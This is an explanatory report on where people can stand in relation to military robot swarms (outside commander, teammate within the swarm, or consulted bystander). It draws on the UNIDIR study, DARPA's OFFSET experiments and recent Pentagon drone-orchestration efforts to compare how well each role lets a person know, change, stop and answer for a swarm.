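# Human roles in military robot swarms: outside commander, teammate within the swarm, or bystander consulted for guidance

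## What a robot swarm is and where a person can stand in relation to it

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate among themselves to pursue a common goal, so a person directs the group rather than each machine. The robots may fly, drive, sail or dive, and one swarm can mix several kinds. Armed forces want swarms to search large areas, guard borders and ships, clear mines, deceive radars and overwhelm air defences. At least eleven states had announced military swarm research programmes by 2021 (Hälterlein, 2025, *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*).

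A remotely piloted aircraft has a person flying it, but a swarm of a hundred aircraft that work out their own routes and divide the targets among themselves has no pilots. A person might instead set the swarm's goal from a command post, work alongside the machines as one of the group, or wait until the swarm sends a request for help. These roles differ in how much the person can learn about the swarm and influence what it does, which matters a great deal if the swarm carries weapons.

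### What counts as a swarm

"Robot swarm" has no agreed definition. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) define it broadly as multiple robots that coordinate their actions to achieve a goal together. They set no minimum size. Some experts they cite would accept two robots, while others want at least 40.

Engineers often define a swarm more narrowly. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes robots that each follow local rules, reacting to their own state, surroundings and neighbours, with no plan for the group anywhere in the system. One of these robots would probably achieve little by itself. This definition excludes systems whose robots have explicit goals, plans and roles, which would rule out some well-known military projects. Commentators regularly describe CODE,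 a US programme for aircraft that cooperate where communications are poor, as a swarm project, but its project manager disagrees. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli liken it to a basketball team, in which each player knows the plan. The broad definition includes CODE, and it is more useful for comparing human roles because those roles arise whether or not a system meets the narrow definition.

Even the broad definition leaves out most drones now in service. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite a figure that a Predator, a remotely piloted military aircraft, can need up to 168 people to keep it in the air for 24 hours. Geopolitical Monitor's *Warfare Evolved* describes sending many piloted drones at one target as using drones en masse, and reserves "swarm" for drones that coordinate and react to one another. Clark, Naiseh and colleagues used a similar criterion in *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm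 Operations*, which reports a workshop with 11 professionals who design, operate or manage unmanned vehicles. They counted flocking, autonomous search patterns and automatic task allocation as swarm behaviour, but not individual control of each vehicle.

Drone light shows are hard to tell apart from swarms by eye. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded all of them, and the drones had no decision-making autonomy. In a 2016 test, the US military released 103 Perdix microdrones from combat aircraft. The Air Force asked for a flight plan for each drone, but the drones determined their own paths in the air, so planners had to learn to think in terms of a box of airspace instead. A spectator could easily have thought the Olympic display was the more advanced of the two. The difference is in the algorithms, so a manufacturer's video of drones striking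 a target together is weak evidence that they form a swarm.

In early 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no military swarm in operational use and described the technology as "rather brittle". Demonstrations had covered narrow tasks such as flying in formation, mapping an area or patrolling a perimeter. These findings are now more than six years old and describe the field as it was then.

Swarms are awkward to direct because of emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from many local interactions and is hard to predict from the rules each robot follows. Kolling and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of animal groups. Each animal has three zones around it. It moves away from neighbours in the first, lines up with those in the second and moves towards those in the third. Depending on the sizes of the zones and the starting positions, these rules produce a loose cluster,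 a rotating ring or one of two kinds of parallel motion. No rule specifies the group's shape, so an operator has no direct command for turning the ring into a column and must do it indirectly, for instance by steering a few members as leaders.

How far this puts a swarm beyond control is disputed. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2016, some participants held that swarms would be inherently unpredictable. Some of the researchers cited by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reply that simple group patterns are predictable even where the details are not, and that careful design and modelling can keep emergence within bounds. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli themselves found no general method for getting from individual rules to group behaviour. Hälterlein is more pessimistic, arguing that designers who copy the adaptability of natural swarms also inherit their riskiness. That seems right for swarms that depend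 heavily on emergence, but not all swarms do. Control also depends heavily on how orders travel once a human has given them.

### Command, control and four ways to pass on an order

In military usage, command is deciding what to do, and control is making sure it is done by passing on orders, watching the results and reporting back so that the commander can decide again. Commanders rarely prescribe everything, and often issue a statement of commander's intent, which gives a mission's purpose and limits and leaves the method to those who carry it out. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) recalls the Allied paratroopers scattered across Normandy by an airdrop in 1944, and suggests that such groups need very little guidance: "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you".

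In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect a swarm to act on an order as general as "take that hill". It could go to an area, look for red objects and form a protective boundary around them, if programmers had first defined "red object" and "protective boundary".

Soldiers and engineers also use "command" and "control" differently. In swarm robotics, "command" generally means the human's instruction, and "control" means the algorithms that turn it into movement. Much of what an army would call control therefore takes place between machines. How much of it a person can see or influence depends on the control architecture, which is the way orders and tasks are distributed within the swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe four such architectures. Suppose a commander wants thirty drones to search a valley for a damaged truck.

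Under centralized control, the order goes to one drone, which assigns each of the others a strip of the valley. The others coordinate through that drone rather than directly with each other, much as airliners coordinate through a control tower. If the controlling drone is lost, the whole search may fail unless another drone with the same abilities can take over, for instance the one with the lowest tail number. Experts whom the two authors consulted added that if a person does the central controller's job, the system is arguably no longer a swarm.

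Under hierarchical control the order goes to, say, three squad leaders, and each divides a third of the valley among nine followers. This makes the swarm less vulnerable to broken communications. But every relay takes time, and the delay grows with the size of the group, so the arrangement reportedly works best in small groups. This is a problem because one of the main reasons for choosing a hierarchy is that the swarm is too large for one controller.

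Ensemble-level control uses no leaders. The commander broadcasts "search the valley" to all thirty drones, which divide the area among themselves. Losing any one drone does not stop the search, and the drones need little bandwidth, but the commander cannot predict where each drone will be.

Under behavioural control, each drone carries a library of programmed behaviours, and the commander selects "search". A drone that finds the truck may switch to "track". The paper compares the library to the standing procedures that soldiers learn for routine situations. The library makes the swarm fairly predictable until the drones encounter something in the valley that no programmed behaviour covers.

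Real swarms will probably combine these. In Scharre's slightly different earlier list, the decentralized options were voting or auctions among the robots and pure emergent coordination. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli move both to a separate heading, coordination, which concerns how the robots carry out a task after the architecture has distributed it. So robots that receive a broadcast order can hold an auction over which of them searches which strip, or coordinate without explicit negotiation.

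The two authors compare the architectures on five attributes: resilience, predictability of behaviour, influence over behaviour, speed and technological sophistication. The rankings are relative judgements rather than measurements, drawn from the literature, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 experts. The authors note that no community of swarm researchers has endorsed the five attributes. No architecture ranks best on all of them. Centralized control is more predictable, because the human gives more detailed orders and they pass through only one intermediary, but it is less resilient. Ensemble-level control is resilient and quick to act on an order, but the operator is less able to predict or influence what happens. More sophisticated architectures are generally less predictable, though behavioural control is a partial exception. The choice of architecture depends on the mission. In the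 authors' example, speed and resilience may matter most in a mass attack on air defences, while predictability may matter more against soft targets.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use speed to mean the time between a human order and the swarm's first action on it. Scharre is describing the time a swarm takes to settle on a good plan, so he only appears to disagree with them when he says that centralized and hierarchical planning can reach a good solution sooner. Thirty drones can start moving as soon as an order is broadcast and still be slow to find the best way to divide the valley among themselves.

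### Three places for a person

All four of Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's architecture diagrams show the human apart from the swarm. In section 4.4 of their study, they add that recent work gives people a wider variety of roles: humans may command the swarm from outside, "operate as teammates within the swarm", or function as bystanders, "only consulted by the swarm when it needs guidance". The passage's only example is DCIST, a US Army Research Laboratory alliance that aims to develop swarms in which humans and robots work as a cohesive team, and it illustrates only the teammate role. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a short brief on the same research, does not mention the three roles.

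Comparing the roles therefore requires constructing definitions. The ones below are based on that one sentence and its example, and their wording is not the paper's.

An outside commander sets the swarm's goals and limits and monitors it through reports, but is not part of it. The robots would coordinate with one another in the same way if the commander left.

An in-swarm teammate is a member of a mixed group of humans and robots and exchanges information with the robots. For example, the person might report a blocked street so that the robots reroute, or a robot might report movement in a building so that the person goes to look or takes cover. Given the experts' caveat about human controllers, the teammate should not be a hub through which everything passes, because the group would then no longer be a swarm.

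A consulted bystander is a person whom the swarm contacts only when it needs guidance. Between requests, the person does not steer the swarm and may not be watching it.

A person's role does not depend on their physical distance from the robots. A soldier who walks among the robots and gives them orders from a tablet is still an outside commander, while an analyst many kilometres away could be a teammate if information flows both ways between the analyst and the swarm.

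The word "bystander" needs care because it had an established meaning in robotics well before 2020. Jean Scholtz, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied what people and robots need to know about each other at different levels of interaction, laying the groundwork in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (2003). An initial list of three human roles grew to five, which Scholtz and Bahrami define briefly in *Human-Robot Interaction*. The right-hand column below matches these five to the swarm roles.

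| Older role | What the person does | Nearest swarm role |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Oversees a number of robots and responds when one needs intervention | Outside commander, with some overlap with the consulted bystander |
| Operator | Works "inside" a robot: sets waypoints, drives it remotely, reprograms it | None, since nobody directs each robot in a swarm |
| Teammate | Works with robots on a task, adjusting as conditions change | In-swarm teammate |
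| Mechanic | Deals with hardware and sensor problems and checks the repair | None |
| Bystander | Shares the robot's surroundings without training | None |

A bystander in this older sense has no part in directing the robot's work. Scholtz and Bahrami give the example of a driver who has to merge in front of a driverless car and only needs to guess what it will do. They tried out ways of measuring such guesses with 20 students and a Sony robot dog. After playing with the dog for ten minutes, the students had to say how it responded to each of eleven voice commands, buttons and visual cues. For half of them the responses were partly random, yet these students were reluctant to call the dog inconsistent, and a number of participants blamed themselves for not working it out. The students could press the dog's buttons, so a bystander in this sense is not always passive, but they had no mission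 to give it and no responsibility for what it did.

A consulted bystander must understand much more, enough of the swarm's situation to give a useful answer, perhaps on whether an attack should go ahead. The closest match in the older scheme is a supervisor who responds to problems but does not keep watch. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) applies the five roles to swarms and sets the bystander aside as less relevant. That is reasonable for someone the robots only need to avoid hitting, but a reader who applied the same judgment to the consulted bystander would dismiss a role that may involve grave decisions.

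Hussein and Abbass also point out that the boundaries between roles are not strict, since a teammate may briefly become a supervisor to change the plan. Different people can hold different roles around one swarm. In the hurricane rescue scenario that Clark and colleagues compiled from their workshop, an operator commands the swarm from outside, allocating drones to blocks of airspace and watching their batteries and connections. An analyst receives reports of casualties from the same drones, asks for more images and decides where to send rescuers. The analyst's role is somewhere between commander and teammate, because the analyst exchanges information with the swarm in both directions but does not search alongside it.

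### Authority over an action is a separate matter

Debates about autonomous weapons usually sort systems differently, by whether a human is in, on, or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, a human on the loop can watch and stop it, and a human out of the loop has no part once the action has begun. These terms describe how much authority a person has over a particular action, but don't specify where the person stands in relation to the swarm.

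An outside commander may be in the loop, approving every strike; on the loop, watching and ready to abort; or out of the loop, launching the swarm and learning the outcome afterwards. A teammate on the ground might hold a veto over the use of weapons, or might only report sightings while an officer elsewhere holds the veto. A consulted bystander is in the loop for whatever question the swarm refers to them and possibly out of it for everything else. Scharre imagines three people dividing the work of one swarm: one monitors the health of the vehicles, another sets goals and a third approves high-risk actions such as the use of force. All three are outside the swarm, but only the third is in the loop for a strike.

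A US Air Force definition quoted in Geopolitical Monitor describes a swarm of small drones "with an operator on or in the loop". Read literally, this definition excludes any group of drones that nobody could stop. It does not specify whether the operator is a commander, a teammate or someone on call.

In research on human performance, "out of the loop" has a second meaning. It describes a person who has lost track of events, whatever their formal powers. In *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a review of 55 articles, Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023) link this loss of awareness to boredom, fatigue and complacency, and warn that long periods on the loop raise the risk of it. An operator can therefore be on the loop under the rules of engagement while being out of the loop in this second sense.

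### Four tests of oversight

The list of roles and the loop terms don't show how well a person can oversee the swarm. The following sections therefore compare all the roles by oversight, which here means a person's ability to know what the swarm is doing, change it, stop it and answer for it. This definition is specific to this report and doesn't come from a treaty or military manual.

Two of the five attributes that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use for architectures partly cover this. Their "predictability of behaviour" is how well an operator can tell in advance how the swarm will interpret and carry out a task. That contributes to knowing, but knowing also includes what happens after launch. Knowing in this sense is usually called situation awareness. The standard model, as Hussein and Abbass describe it, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting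 what comes next. Predictability helps mainly with the third. An operator with a very predictable swarm but a dead video feed would know little about the valley.

"Influence over behaviour" is the operator's ability to intervene and change what the swarm, or any part of it, does. This includes stopping the swarm as well as redirecting it. The two are worth separating because a swarm might respond reliably to a recall signal but have no way to accept a new target list mid-mission. The reverse is also possible, since drones may readily accept new search areas when it is too late to recall a munition already in its final dive.

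The five attributes are technical, and none of them covers answering for the swarm. Whether a person answers for it depends on law, the chain of command and whether that person had a fair chance to pass the other three tests. It also involves the contested standard of meaningful human control. The states in the UN talks agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot be transferred to machines, but they did not agree on how much control a person must have had to be accountable.

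The tests apply to a person in a role with a particular swarm, so the result can change with the swarm's architecture even when the role stays the same. A commander outside a centralized swarm may know roughly where each drone is going but lose the whole swarm when the controlling drone is shot down. The same commander outside an ensemble-level swarm may be able to call off the search with one broadcast, but could not have predicted a minute earlier which drone would be over which house.

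## The case for a commander outside the swarm

The main argument for an outside commander is that someone has to see the whole operation, and this is easiest for a person who is not busy with any one part of it. For example, thirty drones can each search their own strip of a valley properly and still be searching for a truck that has already left, because no single drone can detect that it has gone.

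John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, RAND Corporation analysts who promoted swarming as a way of fighting well before robots could do it, called this overall picture "topsight", a term they took from the computer scientist David Gelernter. They thought an army gains little from decentralization alone and much more from combining it with topsight, because commanders can safely give small, dispersed units more freedom when somebody at the centre understands how the whole battle is going.

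Scharre similarly argues that the commander of a robot swarm should set the intent centrally and leave the execution to the swarm, because detailed central plans are brittle on a fast-changing battlefield, even where communications are good. The scattered airdrop over Normandy ruined the Allies' detailed plans, but it made the small groups of paratroopers nearly impossible for the Germans to counter. A swarm that works this way has no central controller for an enemy to destroy or hijack. In one arrangement Scharre describes, people make the strategic decisions, software moves the squads and assigns their tasks, and the individual robots coordinate by reacting to one another.

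This role also requires less change from armies than the alternatives do. Officers already command by intent, and a swarm would be one more subordinate unit.

The paratroopers, though, had trained for the invasion and knew its purpose, so they could work out what their commanders would have wanted. Robots with a fixed set of programmed behaviours can't do that, so somebody has to turn the commander's intent into instructions they can execute. The US research programme OFFSET tried to do this with hundreds of robots, and its engineers documented every step from the commander's plan to the motors.

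### One order, from the plan to the robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme in 2017 and held its final field experiment in November 2021. The programme sought large teams of cooperating robots that could support ground forces in cities, according to DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020). It aimed to use up to 250 robots at a time.

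In *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, the programme's manager, Chung (2021), compares its design to a team sport, in which the mission is the game and the swarm's tactics are the plays. Each play consists of simple behaviours by individual robots, such as moving to a point. These behaviours rely on skills, which are algorithms for tasks like avoiding obstacles. The commander picks a play and adjusts it to the situation, and the software fills in the details. The contractors Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a complete system on this plan. By March 2021, each had more than thirty plays, such as "Follow Route", "Cordon Area" and "Explore Building".

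Many of these plays need not involve weapons. In one mission, robots found a building of interest and surrounded it, which DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019) compares to firefighters setting up a boundary around a burning house.

Two papers describe Northrop Grumman's system in enough detail to follow a single order through it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) covers the whole system, and *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) covers the screens and headsets people used to direct it.

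Suppose the commander wants to know what is around a building and tells a second person, the swarm operator, who has a three-dimensional map of the town on a laptop. The operator draws an S over the building. The software compares the stroke with recorded examples, recognises the "Scan Building" play and replaces the drawing with an icon. It applies the play to the building nearest the icon. The operator can click on the icon to set how far the drones stay from the walls and how closely the points along their route are spaced. The operator then presses a button to start the scan.

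A central program called PyC2 uses the known shape of the building to plan the scan, and splits the play into jobs for individual robots, mostly of the form "move to this location". It announces the jobs over the radio network, and the robots reply with bids based on their distance from the job, battery, hardware condition and a few other factors. PyC2 compares the bids and assigns each job. The robot's own software then estimates its position, plans a path and steers around obstacles.

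All the robots look out for objects of interest, whatever job they are doing. A robot that finds one broadcasts what it saw and where to the other robots and to the people's screens. On the map, a building has a chequered pattern until the swarm confirms that it is there, and then turns solid. It pulses red if the swarm has found a threat inside and blue if it has found useful information. The commander can also read the reports in a list sorted by priority, and has to acknowledge them to show that somebody has read them. When the scan is over, the play's icon turns green for success or red for failure, and the commander decides what to do next.

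DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) presents the plays as a way to implement "a swarm commander's intent". In Northrop Grumman's system, that intent reached the operator but not the robots. They received tasks with numerical settings, such as an altitude or a distance from a wall, without the commander's reason for wanting the building scanned. If the scan became pointless halfway through, they would presumably finish it unless a person noticed and cancelled it.

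The system was also more centralized than one would expect from Scharre's argument. The robots bid for jobs, but one program ran the auction. Taranta and colleagues preferred this because it made clear which robots would take a job and when, and reduced radio traffic. They accept that "multi-robot system" describes their work more accurately than "swarm". A partner company, Heron Systems, built a version in which the robots ran the auctions among themselves, and demonstrated it in a field experiment at Fort Benning. In that version, robots that had lost direct contact with the command software could still accept jobs through their neighbours, which gave the system some of the toughness of the scattered paratroopers. Northrop Grumman judged the central version the better fit for its needs. That version shows that a person can use a playbook to direct many robots from outside, but it provides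 little evidence of how well a swarm copes without a coordinator.

### What the programme fielded

DARPA planned three increasingly difficult stages. Fifty robots would isolate a target across about two city blocks within half an hour. A hundred would then raid about four blocks, and finally 250 would seize eight blocks in four to six hours. The experiments took place at training sites, most of them mock towns where soldiers practise urban combat.

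| Date | Place | What Northrop Grumman's team tried |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | New York Fire Department training site | Indoor test of the robots' software |
| October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | Software for several robots and a command interface |
| June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | Basic reconnaissance, with tablet and virtual reality controls |
| December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Large-scale networking and a new set of gesture controls |
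| July–August 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Up to 80 robots, with an augmented reality headset for viewing |
| November 2021 | Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky–Tennessee border | Up to 174 robots at once, with a headset that could also give orders |

The pandemic put an end to another experiment planned for January 2021.

For the last experiment, the organisers turned a mock town of about 45 buildings into the hideout of an enemy developing a biological weapon. Northrop Grumman brought 274 robots: 158 quadcopters, 97 small ground vehicles and 19 fixed-wing aircraft that could take off vertically. Together the two contractors had more than 300. Northrop Grumman's single operator controlled up to 174 robots at once, 84 of them aircraft and 90 ground vehicles. The team never reached 250 in an official experiment, which it blames on logistics rather than the technology.

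Williamson and colleagues report smaller numbers for the same event, with forty aerial and twenty ground robots in normal runs and close to a hundred robots in stress tests. Timing may explain the difference, because the team used more robots in each successive run and reached 174 only towards the end. So 174 was the peak, and most of the experience behind the programme's conclusions comes from smaller groups.

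Saying that one person controlled 174 robots also overstates how many things the operator had to think about. For one run, the operator prepared an opening plan that put all the available robots to work using nine icons and fourteen drawn zones, routes and points. Three of the icons were timers. Of the other six, one sent three fixed-wing aircraft over a large area, three sent quadcopters to scan smaller areas, and two sent ground vehicles to zones in the north of the town. As intended, the playbook left the operator managing six tasks, however many robots were carrying them out.

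The swarm was good at searching. In one run, within twenty minutes, 100 robots found about 600 of the objects that the organisers had hidden around the town. In the previous experiment, with a poorer radio network, the robots had found only about a fifth of the objects.

The swarm was much worse at going indoors. SoarTech, another partner company, had demonstrated a team of ground robots searching the inside of a building at Camp Shelby in 2019, some of which stopped along the way to relay messages out. At Fort Campbell two years later, Northrop Grumman's ground vehicles could not locate themselves precisely enough to enter buildings. The team therefore spent most of its time on the first of four phases, deployment and reconnaissance, and hardly attempted the later ones. Taranta and colleagues conclude that one operator can control more than 150 drones. That seems fair for reconnaissance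 in a mapped town. A raid would have required closer coordination and quicker decisions, and the experiment provides very little evidence about whether one operator could have managed it.

The operators were also unusually well prepared. Northrop Grumman's own experts filled all the main roles in the final experiment, and the team left a proper user study for later. (Researchers did measure the workload of OFFSET's swarm commanders, which bears on how many robots a person can oversee.)

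Visitors' experiences give a better idea of how an ordinary soldier might do. About 15 people tried the sketch and headset interfaces in 2020 and about 30 in 2021, including military personnel. The headset let wearers see markers for drones hidden behind buildings and give some orders just by pinching the air in front of a building and naming a play aloud. Visitors liked watching the experienced operators do this, but their own gestures often failed because the developers had trained the recognition software on the main operators' handwriting. One visitor said, "I like the interface when it works." Another mistakenly placed a play at their own feet, and others set off commands by gesturing as they talked.

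Many visitors asked for buttons. Williamson and colleagues reply that buttons for so many commands would clutter the screen or be hidden in menus, and that each operator could train the software before a mission. Their reply is reasonable for a specialist who uses the system every day, but less so for an infantry officer who must take over at short notice.

### Five jobs around one swarm

According to the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, OFFSET's technology could allow "a single service member" to operate hundreds of drones at once. There was a single operator, but that person worked alongside several others. Over five large field experiments, Taranta and colleagues' team divided its work into five jobs, and they report that each grew to involve about as much responsibility as one person could handle without overload.

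The swarm commander sets the objectives, turns them into a plan and changes the plan as the mission develops. The commander watches the swarm on a screen but does not directly command it. The swarm operator turns the plan into plays, passes intelligence to the commander and recommends tactics. A swarm health engineer monitors the radio network and the condition of individual robots, and tries to fix faults remotely. A field operations officer handles launch, recovery, repairs and safety on the ground, with help from field support staff who carry robots and change batteries.

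At Fort Campbell, one person held each of the first four jobs, eight or nine people did field support, and a network engineer from the radio supplier helped. That makes 13 or 14 people for a swarm that peaked at 174 robots, or roughly 13 robots per person. This is far fewer people per vehicle than a Predator, which can need 168, though the swarm's robots were small and cheap and ran for three and a half hours. Taranta and colleagues expect the field support job to shrink as the hardware improves, and they think the field operations officer was needed partly because of the experiments' own logistics and safety rules. They make no such prediction about the first three jobs.

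At least one other person also gave the swarm orders. Williamson and colleagues describe a field operator who walked around the town in an augmented reality headset while the main operator worked from a tower. The field operator, who does not appear among the five jobs, could send idle robots to scan a building and draw no-go zones that then appeared on the main operator's map. The two operators kept each other informed by handheld radio.

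One person was in charge but did not control the swarm alone, or even directly. This is normal in an army, where a company commander does not drive the vehicles. Taranta and colleagues compare the swarm commander's use of the software to that of a platoon or company leader. If anything, the arrangement supports the argument from military habit, because a team of engineers left to organise itself ended up with something like a small headquarters.

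Dividing the work between a commander and an operator changes the skills a commander needs. The commander has to rely on the operator to choose a suitable play and for some information about the swarm. The division also makes it harder to say who did what. If a swarm did something terrible, one person would have made the decision and another, following someone else's plan, would have entered the order. None of the five jobs matches Scharre's separate approver for the use of force, perhaps because OFFSET's robots carried Bluetooth transmitters instead of weapons.

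### Swarms and single operators since 2020

Chung said after the final experiment that OFFSET's capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations", but they did not become routine in the next four years. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that a military drone still typically needed at least one trained person to direct it by remote control for all but the simplest tasks.

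Ukraine has gone further, using drone swarms in combat. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Ukrainian units attacking Russian positions with software from a local company, Swarmer. A typical group had three drones, one to scout the route and two to carry small bombs. The crew marked out a target zone, and the drones coordinated the timing of the strike themselves. This took a planner, a drone operator and a navigator for an attack that would otherwise have required nine people.

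Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's finding that no military swarm was in operational use is therefore out of date, at least under their own broad definition of a swarm. But a crew of three for three drones is far from one person for 150. The swarm does reduce the number of people needed, though from a team that was already small. The crew divides its work much as OFFSET's did, with one person planning and another handling the machines, and all three people are outside the swarm.

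The Pentagon now wants software to take over much of the operator's job. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which adapts commercial technology for military use, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". DIU (2026) describes it as software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for many kinds of machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said people should be able to "work the way they already command", by stating the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want in plain language.

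On 19 November 2026 the Department of War announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed drone fleet across several domains, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who works on unmanned systems for the department, said that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The department will publish the results only when the competition ends, so there are no public figures yet for how many vehicles one person has directed, how often the software misinterpreted an order, or how many other people supported the operator.

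Orders in plain language would solve the problem that OFFSET's visitors had with gestures, since nobody would have to memorise what an S means. But they may be less precise than sketches. A sketch puts an order at an exact spot on the map, where the operator can see it and move it, while "Search the building by the church" might fit three buildings.

A human operator can also push back on a bad order, because the operator knows what the robots can and can't do. In OFFSET, part of the operator's job was to recommend tactics to the commander. Software that only converted English into commands would pass on bad orders too. One visitor to the OFFSET experiments said the interface should warn users who forget to mark a safe landing zone. An orchestrator that could question an order and explain its likely result would replace much more of the operator than one that only translated.

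An orchestrator also does not turn a fleet into a swarm. If it instructs every vehicle and the vehicles never coordinate among themselves, the fleet is more like Intel's Olympic light show than a swarm, however sensibly the vehicles behave. The two might look the same to the commander, but the difference would become obvious when the orchestrator lost contact with the vehicles.

### What an outside commander can know, change and stop

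A commander who watches a map sees icons, which leave out nearly everything about what they represent. Scharre raised the problem in 2015 when he asked how to show people the state of a swarm without overloading them. Someone in the street might notice that the figure in a doorway is a frightened teenager, but the distant commander sees only a symbol marked "person".

Defenders of the role can answer that topsight consists of summaries, provided that the commander can check the information behind them. In OFFSET's software, a user could select any robot, move the view above it, open its live camera feed and read its logs. The software also marked a robot's status as unknown after seven seconds without a signal, and tinted parts of the town dark until a robot had looked at them. Once the robots left an area, its colours faded towards magenta over twenty minutes to show that the information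 was getting old. During the final experiment, the swarm commander used this display to find gaps in the search and change the plan.

This is a good answer as far as it goes, but the experiments made it easier to identify people and objects than it would be in a war. Most of those in the mock towns were printed tags, similar to QR codes. From far away, a robot could read from a tag that it had found a person or an object. From close up, it could read whether the person was hostile, a medic or harmless. The robots rarely had to judge any of this from a person's appearance or behaviour. OFFSET therefore gives decent evidence that a commander can use a swarm's summaries when they are accurate, but almost none about how accurate they would be among real people.

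The commander was not very distant either. At Fort Campbell the commander, operator and health engineer worked from a rooftop at the edge of a town about 300 metres across, and could look up from their screens at the town itself. Local knowledge still mattered, because the digital map left out the trees and the operator had to draw no-go zones around them by hand. In the 2020 experiment the operator had marked a ditch as part of the boundary, and the team checked the drawing by having someone look at the real ditch through the headset. A commander fifty kilometres away would need another way to catch mapping mistakes, such as a trusted person near the robots.

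One of the system's strengths was that the operator could change what the swarm did, within the limits of the playbook. The operator could redraw a search area during the mission, select a few robots by drawing a loop around them, or link plays so that one started only if another had succeeded or failed. The engineers could also add to the playbook at short notice. At Fort Campbell, the team decided that drones with low batteries should land near a collection point instead of wherever they were. The engineers wrote the change and tested it in simulation within two hours, and more than seventy drones were using it that day.

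But a commander can only call plays that the robots can carry out. When the ground vehicles failed to get into the buildings, the operator ran out of useful orders and some of the robots sat idle. The interface can make intervening quick, but Scharre adds that controllers will need training to recognise when to correct a swarm, because some interventions make the outcome worse.

Stopping the swarm was simple in tests. The operator scribbled over a play's icon to cancel it and all the jobs under it. This worked only while PyC2 was running and in contact with the robots. Taranta and colleagues admit that the operator could not command the swarm if PyC2 failed, and they planned to fix this by running the program on the robots themselves. In an emergency, the operator could use a separate radio channel to make every aircraft land immediately and disarm. Raytheon BBN's playbook also had an emergency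 stop.

The operator had the emergency channel, so a commander who wanted to stop everything had to tell the operator to do it. On a shared rooftop that takes a second or two, but it could take much longer if the two were in different places or the operator disagreed. The commander might also hesitate to give the order. Landing every drone on the spot is sensible on a training range, but over a hostile town it would leave dozens of working aircraft in the enemy's streets.

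## The case for a human teammate within the swarm

The US Army alliance DCIST (Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology) promised swarms of humans and robots that would "operate as a cohesive team" (quoted in Ekelhof and Persi Paoli). A soldier in such a swarm would move among the robots, see much of what they see, and act on it without waiting for headquarters to receive the pictures and send an order.

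The case for a human teammate starts from a weakness of central control. *Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology (DCIST) Collaborative Research Alliance* (Piekarski, Sadler and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the programme's early work, describes how groups of robots usually share a picture of the world by reporting to a base station, which keeps one map for everybody. This can work well for small and medium-sized groups. In a large group, the base station reacts slowly to new information, and a robot that loses contact can't pass on what it finds until it reconnects. DCIST aimed to have the members maintain the picture among themselves, and it counted humans as members along with the ground vehicles and aircraft. A drone could then directly warn the soldier beneath it that somebody was on the next roof.

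People and software are also good at different things. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a review from the same Army laboratory, points out that software may have precise algorithms for a technical problem, while a person knows more about the politics of a situation and about changes in strategic aims. A soldier in the street might know that the armed men at a checkpoint changed sides last week, which no programmed behaviour would cover.

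However, a person can supply some of this judgment from a desk. *Physical Robot Swarm Testbed at ARL* (Humann, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated wildfire in which a stubborn couple will not leave until the human commander talks to them through a nearby drone. The case for a teammate therefore rests mostly on speed and on a person at the scene noticing things the cameras miss.

Placing a soldier inside the swarm is also hard to reconcile with DCIST's own aims. The laboratory's 2017 call for proposals mentioned the opportunity to reduce the number of soldiers in harm's way, according to Intelligence Community News' *ARL posts vision for Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems and Technology*. Piekarski and colleagues list more "standoff", or distance from the enemy, among the expected benefits, and a soldier inside the swarm gives up most of that distance. The role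 is compatible with these aims if a few soldiers with many robots replace a larger group and the robots go first into dangerous places, but not if a commander further back could have done the same job.

### What DCIST built

The Army Research Laboratory announced the alliance in October 2017. The U.S. Army's *Battlefield internet technologies, interconnected robots focus of new Army programs* (2017) lists the University of Pennsylvania as the lead, MIT and Georgia Tech as heads of research areas, and three California universities as the other members. Cambridge and New York University also took part in the work of 2019 and 2020, and UNC Charlotte's *Distributed and Collaborative Intelligent Systems*, which announced that the university had joined, lists more than ten institutions. The alliance did basic research, and Philip Perconti, the laboratory's director at the time, spoke of what the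 Army might need 20 to 40 years ahead.

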